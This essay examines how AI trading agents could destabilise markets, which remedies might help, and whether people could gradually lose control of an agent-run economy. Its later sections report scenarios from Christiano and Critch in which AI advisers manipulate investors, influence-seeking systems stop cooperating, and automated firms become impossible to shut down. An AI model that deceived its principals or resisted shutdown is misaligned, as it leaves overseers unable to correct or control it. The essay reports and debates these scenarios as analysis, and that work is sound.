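In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at one price. They had studied brief gaps between the prices of E-mini futures and a fund that tracks the same index. As traders spent heavily on speed, the typical gap shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

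Suppose a market maker offers 100 shares at $10.01 and news raises their value to $10.05. On an ordinary exchange, a trader who is one millisecond faster can buy them before the market maker cancels and make $4. If the exchange instead runs an auction every 100 milliseconds, the market maker can usually cancel in time. The faster trader has an advantage only if the news arrives in the last millisecond before an auction, which happens 1% of the time. If several traders still want the shares, they have to compete by offering a higher price.

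Auctions would do less to stop agents from selling together. If six agents each sell 100 shares into the order book from the first section, two of them get $9.99 a share on an ordinary exchange, three get $9.95 and one gets $9.80. In an auction with the same buyers, all six get $9.80, because that is the highest price at which buyers want 600 shares. Nobody gains by being first there, but the sellers as a group do worse unless the auction attracts new buyers. An offer to buy another 100 shares at $9.95 would raise the price for all six to $9.95.

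Holding auctions every tenth of a second also makes no difference to an agent that takes four minutes to decide. Five-minute auctions would give people and slower agents time to respond, but they could also bunch together sales that would otherwise have been spread out. Wang and Saxena's agents did less damage when each decided at its own pace. Investors may also dislike waiting. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every few seconds until it switched to continuous trading in 2020.

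**Speed bumps.** The US exchange IEX delays orders by 350 millionths of a second, using a long coil of cable. This gives the exchange time to update the prices of certain orders before fast traders can exploit the old ones. The delay is far too short to affect language-model agents. Wang and Saxena found that faster decisions usually deepened falls, because the market had less time to absorb one round of sales before the next. Making agents decide less often might therefore help. Holding each order for a minute would mostly delay the same selling by a minute, unless someone used that time to stop it or find buyers.

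**Charges for crowded strategies.** Regulators could make funds use more of their own money when many others hold the same investments. The fund in the first section, which could hold shares worth five times its own $2,000, had to sell $800 of them after a 2% fall. If this charge had limited it to four times its own money from the start, it would have sold only $480.

However, the charge would worsen the fire sale if regulators raised it only after the fall. If the limit dropped from five to four at that point, the fund would have to sell $2,600 of assets. Regulators would therefore have to raise the charge in calm markets, when funds can least see the need. They would also need to know what many firms own, and even that information would not identify agents that hold different shares but react to the same news. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic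 risk*, propose adjusting capital and liquidity rules for AI more generally, and say that this needs further analysis.

**Limiting dependence on one AI provider.** A regulator could require a large bank to keep a second model ready, or cap the share of important tasks that one provider's models perform. This would help if a provider had an outage or had to withdraw a model. The bank would have to test both systems regularly, since a backup that has never handled real work may fail when needed.

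Using several providers would do less to prevent herding. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, 200 agents divided among three models crashed the market in 92% of runs after the false headline, the same share as when all 200 used DeepSeek. In the 2010-sized crash, moving every agent to Luna helped more than mixing the models. A limit based on the number of providers would therefore not account for how their models react, which matters more.

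The UK's system for critical third parties has a similar gap. Breeden's letter describes it as a way to manage the failure or disruption of a supplier's services. By that description, it would not cover a model that works without interruption while thousands of agents use it to sell the same share.

**Separate markets for agents.** In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomasev and co-authors, mostly at Google DeepMind, call markets where agents trade with each other "sandbox economies". The more permeable a sandbox economy is, the more easily money and losses pass between it and the human economy. Tomasev and co-authors expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default, and want people to design the boundaries deliberately.

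A company could give its agents $10,000 worth of credits to buy data and computing time from other agents. If the price of credits collapsed, the company would lose at most $10,000, as long as nobody had lent money against the credits. An operator could also limit how many credits people exchange for dollars each day, and close the exchange in an emergency.

The boundary would be hard to maintain if the credits became valuable, because people would trade them privately for dollars or borrow against them. Separation also suits new markets better than existing ones. If agents traded ordinary shares on their own exchange, other traders would profit from any gap between its prices and those on other exchanges. Their trades would carry a crash from one exchange to another, much as index arbitrage did between Chicago and New York in 1987.

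## Could people lose control of an agent-run economy gradually?

People could lose control of the economy gradually, but so far this is an argument about incentives, and nobody has observed it happening. Every remedy in the previous section, from auctions to charges for crowded strategies, needs a regulator able to impose it. People might hand one decision after another to AI agents until nobody can impose such a remedy, even without a market crash. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, after the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025).

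### The five premises

The argument usually runs like this:

1. Delegating decisions to agents pays each firm that does it.
2. Competition punishes firms that keep slow human checks.
3. People influence the economy partly because it needs them as workers, investors and decision-makers.
4. As the economy needs people less, their influence shrinks.
5. Once vital services depend on agents, stopping the agents costs so much that nobody believes the threat.

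Firms profit from delegating work to agents because agents work around the clock and can be copied for the price of the computing power. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for human workers but not for agents. Kulveit and colleagues add that when firms expect to automate a job, they stop training people for it, which leaves fewer people able to do the job and makes automation more likely.

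People could gradually lose control if firms that drop human checks gain even a small competitive advantage that lasts. Suppose two brokers each have half the market. One lets agents make every decision and grows 8% a year, while the other pays people to check its agents and grows 5%. The broker with human checks has a third of the market after 25 years and a fifth after 50. But this assumes that the checks cost more than the mistakes they prevent. One accident like Knight Capital's could wipe out many years of extra growth.

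People influence the economy deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible influence matters more. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to keep people reasonably content. In the US, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income pays for people's work.

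People's influence over the economy could shrink even as they get richer. Imagine an economy of $100 in which people spend $70. It grows to $1,000, and people now spend $140. They can buy twice as much, but they direct 14% of spending instead of 70%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

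A threat to switch agents off works only if a shutdown would cost less than leaving them running. Suppose agents run a payment service worth $1 billion a day to the public, and their mistakes cost $300 million a day. If staff could do 90% of the work by hand, a shutdown would cost $100 million a day, and the government should order one. If staff could do only 20%, a shutdown would cost $800 million a day, and the agents' owners might reasonably expect the government not to order one.

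Even then, a patient government might act. A ten-day shutdown would cost $8 billion, but it would pay for itself within a month if it ended the mistakes for good. The premise therefore holds only if replacing the agents also takes a long time, perhaps because nobody remembers how to do the work. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) points to research from 1983 on why this happens. When machines do the routine work, the people who must handle emergencies get less practice.

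Countries already face a similar problem with each other. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (Ngo, 2026) argues that political power depends on what each side could do in the worst case, which ordinary measures of efficiency leave out. Moving factories to China made goods cheaper for Americans but left most US military supply chains dependent on Chinese production.

### Getting what you measure

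The AI researcher Paul Christiano made parts of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019), before it had a name, though he emphasized measurement more than competition. Machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure, such as an investor's wealth on paper. It is much less helpful for goals that are hard to measure, such as the investor's actual control over resources.

For a while, people notice the difference and choose better measures. Eventually the economy becomes too complex for them to do this unaided, and they need more machine learning to check the machine learning. Investors still own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Countries that try to slow the process fall behind economically and militarily.

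Christiano thinks there may be no moment when most people agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for a time. A second scenario in the same essay ends suddenly, when AI systems that have been seeking influence stop cooperating during a crisis.

### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a more specifically economic route. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines a "production web", a group of automated companies that can supply everything they need from each other. There are several versions of the story. These steps combine two of them:

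1. Software companies sell assistants that study a firm's cash flows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly.
2. Firms that don't use the software fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives.
3. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with each other. They include suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and robotic factories.
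4. One firm develops software that can do engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the workers, who leave with generous payments.
5. Banks struggle to keep up with the firms' transactions. Some banks automate themselves, and the firms move their business there.
6. Regulators demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and how it benefits society. Some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose importance.
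7. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down. Governments find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.
8. The firms no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water.

A steel company in this web might sell to a builder, which builds a power station that supplies the steel company with electricity. Each contract makes commercial sense, and for years people get cheap goods from the arrangement. The cheap goods also make it hard to sue the companies, because cases under US competition law mostly depend on showing harm to consumers.

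The order and speed of events can vary. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the fastest version, software organisations that trade in a new digital currency take over most industries in little more than a year. Critch concludes that making one company safe, or shutting it down, would not be enough, because competition would push another to take its place. Governments would also have to reduce the pressure to compete or change how firms deal with each other.

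The story ends in human extinction, which goes much further than losing control of markets. People have already lost that control by the seventh step, when governments can no longer stop the companies. A reader could accept everything up to that point and still doubt the last step.

The story also depends on nearly every firm adopting whatever is most efficient. A review posted under Critch's essay praises it but finds this assumption unconvincing, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to automation. The current behaviour of large banks supports this objection to the second premise. They still refuse to let AI decide trades by itself, and they have not lost their markets to firms that do.

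Regulation can also keep careful firms from losing business to careless ones. The US market access rule has applied to every broker with direct access to an exchange since 2011, so none of them can win customers by dropping the required limits. But in Critch's sixth step, firms respond to rules by moving to countries with looser ones. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more money a restriction costs firms, the harder they will try to get around it. Firms can sometimes defeat a rule they dislike, as happened with Regulation AT, but the market access rule remains in force.

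### Nobody was in charge before

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner could gather all the scattered knowledge that prices combine. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people around the world use less of it, although few of them know why. If nobody has ever directed a market economy, people cannot lose control of one to AI agents.

This objection challenges the third premise, that people have much influence over the economy to begin with. It defeats careless versions of the argument, because prices already surprise people and some companies are already too complicated for anyone to understand. Anyone who fears a loss of control therefore has to say what people would lose that they have now.

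In Hayek's example, the price of tin is useful because it reflects what millions of people know and want. Agents could respond to prices just as efficiently while pursuing goals that no person has. The market would still coordinate buyers and sellers, but people's wants would have little effect on what it produced.

People could also lose the power to change the rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. By this standard, people could still control an economy in which agents made every trade, as long as they could change what the agents were allowed to do.

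### Owners, voters and taxes

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) accepts that people may stop earning wages but not that they would therefore lose economic power. Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

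*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes legally recognised companies run by AI, similarly argues that people would still elect representatives and regulate AI. Both objections are to the fourth premise, because people would keep their influence through law even if the economy no longer needed their work.

One reply is that owners can keep their property and still lose their power. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the example of the English aristocracy in an interview with Wiblin. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Savers today could also miss out. One commenter, replying to Davidson on behalf of Kulveit and colleagues, noted that most people in the US and Canada at the time had no legal way to invest in companies such as Anthropic.

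Davidson answered that barriers to investing would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest rather than transfer it to AI systems. That seems right as long as AI systems cannot own property. If they can, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects in his essay *Dos Capital* that the best returns will go to AI systems told to seek them, until those systems control all the capital. Lawmakers should therefore be wary of letting agents own assets that no person can claim.

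Another reply is that property and taxes work only if the state enforces them. Someone who loses their savings may have nothing left if they have no wages to live on. If citizens live on government payments, the government also gains power over them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because addressing people's economic weakness this way makes them more dependent on politics.

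States that live on oil revenue offer some evidence of what could follow. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments with such income have little reason to look after their people, and calls for a tax on AI use before governments lose their incentive to pass one. It goes too far in claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since both are high-income countries. Their citizens are better described as relatively disempowered, since they are prosperous but have little say in government. Norway also has large oil revenues but has remained a democracy, perhaps because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. This suggests the timing of reforms matters.

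Formal authority can also outlast real authority. A commenter on Davidson's essay pointed out that British tax officials still collect money in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another reader replied that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, and later kings gave way partly to avoid the same fate, so the history supports a violent loss of power at least as well as a gradual one.

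Davidson concludes that the process would more likely give a few people enormous power than disempower everyone. If developers succeed in making AI do what its users want, Davidson guesses that disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. An extreme concentration of power might feel much like disempowerment to most people, but someone could still stop the agents, though they might not want to.

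### Customers and workers

Companies ultimately need someone to buy what they make. Davidson argues that even if AI produces nearly everything, people with money will decide what is worth producing. People would then keep a role as customers, which the third premise leaves out of its list of workers, investors and decision-makers.

The reply is that firms can keep much of the money moving among themselves. A company might earn $100 million and spend $95 million of it on computers, and the computer maker might spend most of that on power stations. On paper, all of this spending is investment for shareholders, who will receive the profits one day. A shareholder who wants cash now can sell the shares, but only to someone else who is willing to wait. If shareholders can insist on a payout, people's demand still governs the economy, so the objection depends on whether shareholders can enforce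 their legal rights in practice.

People may also keep some of their importance as workers. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, an essay by the economist Brian Albrecht, explains that workers' share of income would fall to zero only under extreme conditions, such as machines being able to replace people perfectly in every task. The economist Patrick Francois expects that people will still have to manage the relationship between human decision-makers and their machines, however productive the machines become.

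Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require workers' share of income to reach zero. A fall from 60% to 10% would greatly reduce what workers could buy and what they paid in tax. But workers with a small share of income can still have a lot of bargaining power. If people still did a few essential jobs that no machine could do, they could halt much of the economy by striking, as air traffic controllers can ground airlines that employ far more people.

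The change may also include a stage in which people and AI work together. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. A trader on such a team would keep a job and a title, but whether they kept any influence would depend on how often they could overrule the assistant without losing money or the job.

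### Governments can close markets

Governments have repeatedly stopped markets and rewritten the rules. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the US for a week, and Congress then passed laws that reshaped banking. The London Metal Exchange also suspended nickel trading for about a week in March 2022 and cancelled roughly $12 billion of trades. These cases are evidence against the fifth premise, because the authorities carried out shutdowns that were very expensive for some of the people involved.

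However, both followed an obvious crisis, and a gradual loss of control might not produce one. Christiano warns that if people deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that persuades them to act. The fallback in 1933 was also simpler, because bank clerks kept records on paper and many shops accepted IOUs. If agents handled wages, food deliveries and payments, closing everything for a week could be far more harmful.

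Davidson is more hopeful because the change would be slow. People would see the problem developing and understand it better than they do now, and they could use AI to help solve it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual loss of control for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Any long interruption would give governments more time to respond.

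The objection is strong today because banks still have staff and older software that can take over, and few firms have given agents much authority. It will weaken if firms let those alternatives disappear. But a government may only need to be able to withdraw agents from one service at a time, while people or simpler programs take over, rather than switch them all off at once.

### Signs to look for

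Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. With these and a few other measures, researchers could test the argument that people might gradually lose control before the loss became permanent.

| Measure | Would support the argument | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
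| Trade between agents | A growing share serves no purpose that a person chose | It grows, but within budgets and rules that people set and change |
| Firms that keep human checks | They steadily lose business to firms without them | They keep their customers, because they make fewer mistakes or because rules bind everyone |
| Profits of automated firms | Owners cannot get the money out | The money reaches people as dividends, wages or public spending |
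| Costly new rules | Governments drop them when firms threaten to leave | Governments enforce them and firms comply |
| Drills without agents | Services fail and staff cannot restore them | Services continue, even if they are slower |

People could keep control of a market even if all its trade were between agents, so the share of such trade is a poor measure of lost control by itself. If everyone's agent bought groceries from a supermarket's agent, each customer could still switch shops or stop buying. It would be more worrying if agents were spending a growing amount under budgets that no person had approved. To measure that spending, banks and exchanges would need to record which payments and orders come from agents and who authorized them.

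Drills would test the fifth premise most directly. A bank could withdraw its agents from payments for an hour on a quiet Sunday, and later for a full working day, to measure what share of normal payments its staff and simpler software could process. If that share fell from 90% to 70% and then 40% in three successive years, the bank would be losing its ability to work without agents, even if its customers had noticed nothing. A single bank could get a good result by relying on other banks whose agents were still running, so the central bank would have to include several banks in the same drill.
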